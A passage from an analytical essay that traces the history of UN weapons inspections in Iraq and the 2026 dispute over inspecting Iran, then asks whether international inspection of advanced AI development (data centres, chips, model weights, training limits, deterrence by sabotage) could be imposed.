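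UNSCOM told the Council in April 1995 that there was a high risk that Iraq had used these materials for weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted having run an offensive biological programme but denied putting any germs or toxins into weapons.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

On 8 August 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had been in charge of all of Iraq's weapons programmes. Ekeus went to Amman to question him, and Kamel recognised the interpreter as one of the spies he had planted in UNSCOM.

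Before learning what Kamel would say, Iraq claimed that he had been hiding information from both the government and the inspectors, and led UNSCOM to a chicken farm that supposedly belonged to him. Crates there held about 40 tons of documents, videotapes, computer disks and weapons parts. Iraq withdrew the biological declaration it had made that month and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them for use in the Gulf War. It later gave totals of 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

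UNSCOM deserves credit for the first admission, which came five weeks before Kamel left, but it is much less clear that Iraq would have admitted to the weapons if he had stayed. In its 1999 report, circulated by Türk and van Walsum, UNSCOM said Iraq had "very substantially misled" the inspectors for four years. They had to withdraw some favourable conclusions, most of which they had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

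Iraq had also continued some forbidden work under long-term monitoring. UNSCOM staff in a former Baghdad hotel watched dozens of factories through cameras. Iraq had refused cameras at two missile-engine test stands in June 1993, then accepted them after the Council threatened "serious consequences". According to FAS, Iraq spent part of 1993 and 1994 trying to copy the gyroscopes that guide Scuds, using staff and buildings that UNSCOM was monitoring. A camera may not show whether a gyroscope on a workbench is for a legal missile or a banned one.

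Iraq was also still buying parts abroad. Some sophisticated guidance components for long-range missiles arrived in July 1995, and Jordan intercepted a larger shipment that November. Iraq denied trying to buy them. UNSCOM then recovered more of the same parts from the Tigris, where the Iraqis involved in the purchase had apparently dumped them.

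## How inspection of Iraq broke down, and what was found after 2003

By the end of the 1995 disclosures, Iraq had admitted to much of what it had hidden, and it expected something in return. Resolution 687 had promised to end the embargo on Iraqi exports, which were mostly oil, once Iraq disarmed. But the inspectors could only report on whether Iraq had disarmed. The Security Council decided whether to end the embargo, and the United States had a veto there.

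### What disarmament would buy

According to *A Hope, Not a Policy*, a chapter in a history of American policy on Iraq, Democrats who opposed the Gulf War argued before it began that the United States could make Iraq undo its weapons programmes by keeping sanctions in place after Iraqi forces left Kuwait.

Resolution 687 set different terms for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, lifting the export ban depended only on Iraq's disarmament and the Council's approval of the programme for a fund to compensate victims of the invasion (Stephanides, 1998). The terms for imports were much vaguer. The Council would review that ban every 60 days in light of Iraq's "policies and practices", including whether it had obeyed all the other resolutions.

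American officials soon ignored the difference. On 22 May 1991, eight days after the first inspection began, Secretary of State James Baker told Congress that the United States would never normalise relations with Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991), in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, reported that the United States would keep the sanctions in place while Saddam ruled, and that this went beyond the ceasefire terms. Britain took the same position, according to MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991). The resolution's drafters had left some room for this by making its language on whether Saddam could stay purposefully ambivalent, according to ADST's *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015), an oral history based on the account of the American ambassador to the UN.

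Madeleine Albright, a later secretary of state, was even clearer in her *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by obeying every resolution, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". The next day Iraq's ambassador to the UN replied by quoting paragraph 22 in *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Government of Iraq, 1997). He left out the compensation fund but was right about oil exports, while Albright had a better case on imports.

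The ambassador also claimed that sanctions had killed about a million Iraqis. Later surveys suggest that the Iraqi government greatly exaggerated the number of child deaths. But the shortages were severe, and ordinary Iraqis had no say in whether their government disarmed.

Albright believed that Saddam would start rearming once he was free of sanctions and inspectors, and she was probably right. But her policy left the inspectors with nothing to offer him. The policy helps explain why Iraq later stopped trying to satisfy the inspectors, when it had few weapons left to protect. It doesn't explain why Iraq cheated in the first place, because Iraq decided to hide missiles in April 1991, before Baker spoke.

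### Looking for the people who hid things

In March 1996, UNSCOM began inspecting the organisations it thought were hiding weapons and documents. The most important, the Special Security Organisation and the Special Republican Guard, had helped to hide forbidden material, but they also protected Saddam from assassins and coups. An inspector looking for missile records might learn where Saddam's bodyguards slept and how they communicated. Even if these units were hiding nothing, Saddam had good reason to keep foreigners away from them, particularly as the CIA was backing a coup attempt that his security services broke up that June.

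Iraq blocked several of these inspections. In June 1996 Ekeus agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq called sensitive, which let in only a few inspectors at first. SIPRI's *Iraq*, a 1998 fact sheet from a Swedish peace research institute, says that Saddam won important concessions on how UNSCOM operated. It also says that Iraq backed down each time other countries were clearly ready to use force, but that each crisis left those countries less willing to use it again.

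Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, replaced Ekeus in July 1997. That October France, Russia and China abstained when the Council threatened to ban Iraqi officials from travelling. Six days later Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave, and in November it expelled them. Butler withdrew most of the others, and a week later Russia persuaded Iraq to let all the inspectors return. During the standoff, President Bill Clinton said Saddam had ensured that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts".

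Iraq then refused to open eight "presidential sites", with more than a thousand buildings, including palaces, guest houses and offices. In February 1998, as American forces prepared to bomb, Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad and negotiated a compromise that let inspectors enter the sites if senior diplomats went with them. The Los Angeles Times' *Albright Says Iraq Deal Satisfies Main U.S. Goals* reported that Republicans were attacking the agreement. Trent Lott, their leader in the Senate, said, "It is always possible to get a deal if you give enough away."

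The inspectors toured all eight sites in March and April and found no weapons. They also found hardly any documents or computers, because the Iraqis had largely emptied the buildings, which was no surprise after months of argument. The inspectors could not tell from the tours whether anything had been there before.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

UNSCOM needed American satellites to find the calutrons, but its dependence on governments also gave those governments an opportunity to spy. In 1996 inspectors began carrying radio scanners to record Iraqi security units as a team approached a site, hoping to hear someone order the removal of documents. British, Israeli and American specialists helped interpret the recordings. The eavesdropping was aggressive but within UNSCOM's purpose, because the inspectors were looking for things Iraq had hidden.

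In 1998 the Americans took over the eavesdropping and gave UNSCOM little of what they learned. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who had led many of the concealment inspections, resigned that August, complaining that Washington was both restraining the inspectors and using them. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden listening devices in the radio equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used them to intercept Iraqi military communications.

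Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, often to excuse its own obstruction. The central charge was true, and the intercepted conversations that revealed how Saddam's guards hid documents could also help someone kill him. But UNSCOM was not just a front for spying, since its inspectors destroyed a great many weapons.

UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, says in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that UNSCOM's closeness to certain governments created a "strong perception" that it was under American influence. That wording understates what the newspapers had found. A 2021 article in The Conversation that otherwise defends the inspections says the spying allegations contributed to UNSCOM's end.

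### The bombing of December 1998

In August 1998 Butler told Iraq that he could not yet certify it as disarmed. Iraq stopped co-operating with new inspections but let the monitoring of known sites continue until 31 October, when it stopped that too. The same day, Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support removing Saddam from power, so Iraq had little reason to expect much from further co-operation.

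In mid-November Clinton ordered air strikes and called them off at the last moment, when Iraq gave in. A month later Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. He withdrew them, and on 16 December the United States and Britain started four days of bombing while the Council was still discussing his report. The military analyst William Arkin counted about 100 targets, of which only 13 were connected with missiles or chemical or biological weapons and 49 belonged to the regime's leadership and security forces.

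Iraq did not let the inspectors return for nearly four years. It had given way when threatened with force, but inspection ended once force was used, as in the Ruhr in 1923. Saddam had even less to lose by refusing inspection than the German government had, because Iraq had already been bombed and was still under sanctions.

Charles Duelfer, Butler's American deputy, blames both Saddam and the Security Council in Fox News' *US ignoring lessons from Iraq inspection regime?* He says that the Council's will weakened from the day it created the inspections and that Saddam knew some members would never agree to use force. He also accuses Russia of helping Iraq prepare for inspections that were meant to be a surprise. Iraqi records captured later listed Russian officials and offices among the recipients of rights to buy Iraqi oil, which they could resell at a profit. The list is good evidence that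 Iraq tried to buy influence, but weaker evidence that the payments changed Russian policy, because Iraq owed Russia billions of dollars and Russia wanted sanctions lifted anyway.

### UNMOVIC's return

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. UNMOVIC hired its own staff on UN contracts, whereas most of UNSCOM's experts had been lent by governments, which paid their salaries. It also assigned planning and analysis to different people, because UNSCOM's small staff had been too busy preparing inspections to study the results.

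The Council offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq co-operated for 120 days. France, Russia and China again abstained, and Iraq refused the offer. Blix's inspectors trained and waited until the autumn of 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. On 8 November the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections resumed on 27 November.

UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It could go almost anywhere quickly, including the presidential sites where diplomats had to accompany inspectors in 1998. It found a few empty chemical warheads and some old documents. It also established that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, had exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, by 33 kilometres in one test. Iraq protested, then began crushing the missiles under supervision, and had destroyed 72 by the time the inspectors left.

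American and British intelligence had recommended several dozen sites for inspection. Blix later said that his teams found something at only three of them, and no forbidden weapons at any. On 7 March 2003 he told the Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The IAEA reported the same day that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

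### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group had more than a thousand people, control of the country, and many of Iraq's senior scientists and officials in custody. Its first leader was David Kay, who had spent four days in a Baghdad car park in 1991. He resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong". Duelfer took over and published the main report that autumn. Its findings were much closer to the inspectors' than to those of the American government:

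| Weapons | Inspectors' position in March 2003 | Survey Group's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No evidence of a revived programme | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 |
| Chemical | No stocks found, but thousands of old bombs unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its hidden stocks in 1991 and did not resume production |
| Biological | No stocks found, but no proof that Iraq had destroyed all its anthrax | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 or 1992 and gave up the programme in the mid-1990s |
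| Missiles | Al Samoud 2 exceeded the range limit | No Scuds left, but designs for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres |

The report also said that Saddam wanted to recover some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. It found no written plan for doing so and relied largely on interviews with his imprisoned aides, who were inferring his intentions from his remarks. He probably did want the weapons back, but intentions are much harder to inspect than factories, and no inspectorate could have certified that he had stopped wanting them.

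American troops later came across about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, all made before 1991. Many had leaked or corroded, but some still injured the soldiers who handled them. Iraq had probably lost track of most of them. The discoveries show that even an army occupying the country couldn't be sure the last weapon was gone. They don't support the case for war, which concerned active programmes.

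### Why a mostly disarmed state looked guilty

Saddam's fear of Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years and had three times its population, may well have made him reluctant to open his military sites. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the Americans would react to his keeping inspectors out. A popular explanation is that he was also bluffing about having banned weapons in order to deter Iran. This seems doubtful, because a bluff requires some hint that the weapons exist, and Iraq consistently denied having any, including in a declaration of about 12,000 pages that it handed over in December 2002.

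The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives a more convincing account in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on captured Iraqi records. A government that has lied about its weapons has to decide how much to admit. Inspectors will keep looking if it admits too little, but admitting everything proves that its earlier declarations were false and may lead to punishment. Iraq's leaders argued about which was worse. The events of 1995 could only have strengthened the case of those who feared admitting more, because Iraq's new admissions made UNSCOM trust it less, and the sanctions stayed.

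American officials made the dilemma harder by saying that even full compliance would not be enough. Still, Iraq's leaders had brought much of it on themselves by lying to inspectors for four years. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, admitted this in 1993 and invited inspectors to check. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in a similar way ten years later. UNMOVIC notes that inspectors accepted both countries' declarations without incident. Both governments had volunteered, so inspectors had not already caught them lying.

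Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam's government had trouble making officials co-operate. Scientists who had spent years under orders to hide documents did not always believe new orders to hand them over. In January 2003 inspectors found some 3,000 pages at a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. The papers concerned old work, but storing them in a private house looked like concealment.

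Fear of Saddam could also distort the record. The Survey Group learned that Iraqi scientists had dumped deactivated anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and were too frightened to tell anyone. They stayed silent even in 2003, when inspectors badly needed to know what had happened to the anthrax and the answer could have helped Iraq.

Even attempts to comply could look suspicious. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, played the Council a recording of an Iraqi officer ordering another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, and presented it as evidence of hidden weapons. The recording could be read that way, but historians who studied the captured records for the American military concluded that such orders were part of a clean-up, meant to ensure that inspectors found nothing left over from the old programmes.

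The last difficulty was that Iraq had to prove it had no banned weapons left. UNSCOM compared everything Iraq had made or bought with everything it had used or destroyed, and any gap could mean either hidden weapons or poor wartime records. The Iraqi document on chemical bombs that an inspector found in 1998, for example, left roughly 1,000 tonnes of agent unaccounted for. In March 1997 Albright said that Ekeus thought it highly likely that Iraq still had a working Scud force. Eight months later UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of the imported missiles.

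UNMOVIC calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". This is fair, though Iraq made the task much harder in 1991 by destroying its weapons without witnesses. The explanations for why Iraq looked guilty mostly apply to different years. Until 1995, it was in fact violating its disarmament obligations. After that, distrust, fear and missing evidence explain why it looked guilty better than deterrence does.

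### Inspection or force

Defenders of the inspectors can point out that Iraq had no stockpiles, and that the UN had come closer to saying so than the governments that went to war. UNMOVIC argues that monitoring deterred Iraq from restarting work, and that Iraq resumed forbidden missile projects only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there. The timing supports this, but UNMOVIC's argument omits the guidance parts that Iraq smuggled in during 1995, while the monitoring cameras were running. UNMOVIC also claims that Iraq could not hide forbidden programmes "in their entirety". This is true but not very reassuring, since Iraq hid its biological weapons for four years.

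The opposing view is that only force made any of this possible. Iraq gave way over helicopters in 1991, missile equipment in 1992 and access in November 1998 because it expected to be attacked. It let UNMOVIC in when an invasion force was gathering. UNMOVIC agrees that military, political and economic pressure was crucial, so the two views differ less than they seem to. Threats got inspectors into Iraq, but bombing could not have replaced the inspectors who traced 17 tons of growth medium through suppliers' invoices and matched the serial numbers of buried engines.

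They disagree about what would have happened if the United States had not invaded. Blix wanted a few more months of inspections, followed by permanent monitoring. By early 2003 more than 200,000 American and British troops were waiting around Iraq, and no government was going to keep them there for years. If they had gone home, Saddam might have started obstructing the inspectors again, as he had after every earlier crisis. But he had almost nothing left to hide, and restarting a programme under inspection would have taken years. More inspection would have been a reasonable risk, and it would have cost far less than the war.

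### Whether anyone could use these powers again

UNMOVIC thought that the power to go anywhere at any time was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections". That power came from Iraq's defeat in war and a united Security Council, and most inspected states will have faced neither. UNMOVIC preferred inspections that begin co-operatively, but it wanted pressure behind those too. It also recommended that inspectors be completely independent of governments and have a precise mandate. Resolution 687 had combined sweeping access for inspectors with a promise to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq used that promise to dispute the access.

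Taylor (2004), a former UNSCOM chief inspector, proposed in *Building on the Experience* that the UN keep some of its inspection capacity in a small permanent body. If the Security Council gave it a mandate, the body could call on a list of experts for special cases. Taylor warned against using it as a substitute for treaty inspections. The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007 without creating a successor.

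### Proposals for Iran

The model came up again in the war with Iran. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they began a wider war with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA has not been able to check what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further.

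In March 2026 Duelfer, in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran*, predicted that the war would end with a political agreement and an intrusive inspection system. He described the Iraqi inspections as coercive disarmament rather than arms control, and noted that they were based on a ceasefire, so the coalition could resume fighting if Iraq failed to comply. But he doubted that the Security Council would create another UNSCOM or that the United States could run inspections alone. He also doubted that the IAEA could get similar powers, since it answers to many governments. He mentioned Trump's Board of Peace or a new organisation as possibilities without recommending either. He warned that inspectors would work among ruined bunkers and unexploded bombs, with a serious risk of casualties.

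In *A Post-War Model for Verifying Iran's Missile Arsenal*, Freilich (2026) drew on Iraq and other cases to propose controls on Iran's missiles, including a full baseline declaration, intrusive inspections, monitoring of test launches and limits on solid-fuel production. Freilich presented these controls as an ideal and acknowledged that Iran had always rejected limits on its missiles.

The memorandum that the two governments signed in June was very different. It declared an end to the fighting and gave them 60 days to negotiate a final deal, according to i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official*. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The baseline method for handling its enriched uranium was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. The United States would immediately let Iran export oil, would lift the US naval blockade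 within 30 days, and would end all sanctions on a schedule to be agreed. Gulf News' *US-Iran deal* adds that a binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal.

Iraq had been told to disarm first and wait for the Council to end its embargo. Iran had negotiated some of its sanctions relief in advance, which was sensible given what had happened to Iraq. But the memorandum did not settle when inspectors could visit the bombed sites. Trump claimed Iran had accepted inspections "long into the future", while Tehran said it had decided nothing (Sim, 2026, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected his inspectors to go, but Iran said they could come only after a final deal (News Channel 5 Nashville, 2026, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, an Associated Press report). Iran also wanted sanctions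 lifted first, and Trump threatened to cancel the technical talks (ANI, 2026, *IAEA Chief Hopes to Inspect Iran Nuclear Sites Soon*).

No final deal had followed by the end of November. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September, but not the bombed sites. According to a confidential IAEA report dated 13 November, described by the Associated Press and relayed in JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, the agency did not know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held any nuclear material. Grossi proposed a step-by-step approach, starting with technical talks and a status report on the sites that had not been attacked, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. Iran refused to discuss the proposal while under threat.

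On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The newsletter *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Savage Minds) says that Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and regards the demand for access as a way to gather intelligence for more attacks. Iran has an obvious interest in saying this, and the newsletter cites no proof. But after what American intelligence did with UNSCOM's cameras, the IAEA will find it hard to persuade Iran that inspectors would report only to the agency.

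## Could inspection of advanced AI be imposed?

An inspector could at least visit Iran's bombed enrichment plants. To restrict another country's AI, a government would have to check data centres, computer chips, software that fits on a portable drive, and the work of thousands of researchers. No government has yet tried to force another to accept such checks. Most of the proposals aim to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

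### Who could impose it

A country that won a war could demand to inspect the loser's AI work, much as the Allies inspected German factories, but only if it won so thoroughly that the loser preferred inspection to more fighting. Most of the leading AI work happens in the United States and China, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which Germany, Japan and Iraq did not have when they accepted inspectors. Invading either country would risk a nuclear attack on the invader's own cities, so nobody is likely to occupy them.

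The two countries could still fight a limited war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. The winner might then decide who gets the chips. But, like Britain after the Falklands War, it probably could not dictate much else.

A coalition would have a better chance of imposing inspection on a state outside an agreement. It would need both the United States and China, because either could otherwise supply the outsider with chips and veto a Security Council resolution against it. It would also need good intelligence and a credible threat. Most countries import their AI chips, so the coalition could start by cutting off the outsider's supply. This would work best against a state with no nuclear weapons and no powerful protector. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite United Nations sanctions.

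The first country to develop a decisive AI system might also try to set terms for everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two advantages it could gain. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, destroy a rival's power grid by cyberattack, but the rival could still fire its nuclear missiles. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also stop the missiles, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or by building an effective missile defence.

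A state could safely force inspectors on another nuclear power only if it had a strategic monopoly, and nobody knows whether AI can provide one. The state would also have to keep control of its AI system, and its rivals would have good reason to attack before the system was ready. If the state succeeded anyway, it would probably still want inspectors to make sure that nobody was building a second such system.

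### Data centres and chips

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the largest projects use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. Iraq disguised the power supply of its uranium plant at Tarmiya by using one underground cable, but a data centre this large needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

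But satellites cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, since the same chips can do both. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could let an owner keep chips connected by slow cables, because training with 2025 methods required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did. Remote monitoring would be less intrusive, but current systems probably have security holes that owners could exploit. Until more secure systems exist, inspectors would have to stay on site or the owner would have to switch the chips off.

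It is even harder to check that a finished model is not doing something dangerous, such as helping to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. AI has improved a lot since then, so inspectors would probably face this problem from the start.

Chips offer the best chance of a baseline. Only a few companies can make the advanced ones, and inspectors could compare their sales records with what each country declared. UNSCOM counted Iraq's Scud missiles this way. But chips are much easier to resell than missiles, and a country can use chips that stand somewhere else. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced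 computing power from data centres it rented abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Inspectors confined to China would miss the rented third, as the Control Commission missed German tank training in Russia. (The forecast does not allow for the American restrictions of November 2026, which target both routes.)

### Weights and open models

Finished models are much harder to find than data centres. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors in Iraq could dig up a destroyed missile and read the serial number on its engine. A deleted file leaves no such remains, and its owner may have other copies, so a government could never prove that it had deleted them all.

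Somebody who has kept a copy still needs chips to run it, but perhaps not many. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would just fit, so somebody could run it on an unmonitored cluster. That cluster could serve only a few users at a time, so the limit would still prevent anyone from secretly running thousands of copies.

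Some developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stayed the same, a country that inspectors had kept from training its own powerful model could download one as good as the best closed models about four months after foreign companies had built them. Any agreement would therefore have to bind the companies that publish models as well as the country under inspection, and it could not recall models already published.

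### Limits on training and research

Scher and colleagues would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table gives their main limits. The last column shows how long the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take to reach each limit at half its maximum speed.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | Free | Up to two weeks |
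| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Banned | Over four years |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ operations | Banned | Over 4.8 months |

Small clusters seem fairly unlikely to undermine the ban on large new models, since few people would wait the four years that training one would take. The limit on further training is weaker, because an unmonitored cluster could exceed it in about five months. The limits are also low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, each took four or five times as much computing as the draft would allow.

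A fixed technical limit soon goes out of date, as the Nine Rules for German aircraft did. According to one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would need about 1/81 as many after four years, and the 16 chips could train it in 18 days instead of four years. The head of the draft's technical body could tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, but if methods kept improving for long enough, inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers.

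Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. They would control or ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train models outside monitored data centres. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The Allies made German institutes apply for licences, but this draft relies more on monitoring researchers. Inspectors would interview them, track who employs them, and place auditors in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research.

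How well this would work depends on how many people they had to watch. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and, allowing for companies that don't publish contributor lists, estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Governments could keep a register of 5,000 people. But an interviewer learns only what a researcher is willing to say, and researchers would keep their tacit knowledge whatever the inspectors did. According to the draft's notes, a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers might also escape notice.

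### Reciprocal verification

Some researchers want rules on AI, with countries checking each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical methods are not feasible yet, but that physical access to data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A state that defeated one check might still fail another. But Baker and colleagues say the technology needs significant progress before governments could rely on it with confidence.

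Rivals will resist the alternative, physical access, more than anything else. American and Soviet inspectors could count each other's missiles without learning how to build them, but an AI inspector may need to stand beside machines that hold a company's most valuable secrets, and possibly a government's. American companies would worry that Chinese inspectors were there to steal model weights, and China knows how American intelligence used UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. They would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, where a suspicious rival would most want to look.

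Their draft is also not fully reciprocal. Any party could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But each inspection would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China and could later admit other members. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of itself, while other parties could not unless they joined the Council.

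Each country would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating. The draft provides for this by giving both countries all the data that its technical body collects. This may be the best arrangement that two nuclear powers would accept.

### An agreement enforced against outsiders

Scher and colleagues would deny advanced AI chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, any party could respond, starting with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacking party would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to change the country's government or occupy the country permanently.

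The attack would end once the coalition had verified that the threat was gone. A country under attack could therefore stop the bombing by letting inspectors in, which is very close to the choice Iraq faced in 1991. One important difference is that the countries sending inspectors would themselves have accepted the same limits on training. The German delegation had asked the Allies for this kind of reciprocity in 1919. It would remove some of the grievance, though perhaps not much, since outsiders would have no vote on the limits and would have to give up their large clusters.

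A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, destroy or hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China comply. One possible answer, mentioned in the draft's notes, is for each country to let the other install kill switches in its data centres.

The main danger is that a government would attack a country that had not signed the agreement, relying on its own judgment of the evidence. In 2003 the American and British governments were confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. Under the draft, the Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a verdict against itself. The draft justifies early attacks under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but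 that article recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would not call training an AI model an armed attack.

The precedents in the draft's notes are also less encouraging than they look. The notes cite the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a response to Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM, but inspectors stayed out for nearly four years afterwards. They also cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025, after which the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips but might well miss the model weights, and the coalition would then know less about what was left.

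Scher and colleagues reply that a clear threat makes an attack less likely to be needed, and that written limits make it harder to misuse. They also believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable. If they are right about the danger, the risk of bombing the wrong building may be worth taking. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller will see the agreement as permission for two superpowers to bomb its computers.

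### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling its training runs and eventually, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each country would know this, so none would try to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues say the leading AI powers are already in this position.

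This approach requires information, though not inspectors with legal powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some transparency into data centres, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and sites far from cities. Governments might well end up negotiating visits to get the information their threats depend on.

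The threat might also become harder to carry out in a limited way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which on the whole finds deterrence promising, warns that countries may learn to protect their projects against spies and hackers. Their rivals could then threaten them only with missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

A government may also decide in the end not to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far riskier, and the attacker might not be sure that the data centre it targeted was training anything unusual.

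### Using a lead to set terms

One group of countries might instead try to stay so far ahead that the others accept its terms. Scher and colleagues describe this as racing ahead while slowing opponents, and cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should secure its own chip supply, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips, and gain clear military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries preferred to accept the same bargain and stop competing. It would presumably want to check that they had stopped, though the essay is not about inspection.

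This strategy has the advantage of offering the other side something, as the Western Allies did when they admitted West Germany to NATO. But the coalition's adversaries could reasonably see it as a bid for the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, and they might sabotage it before it succeeded.

The US lead over China may also be too short to use. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). A government that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept inspectors who might stay for decades.

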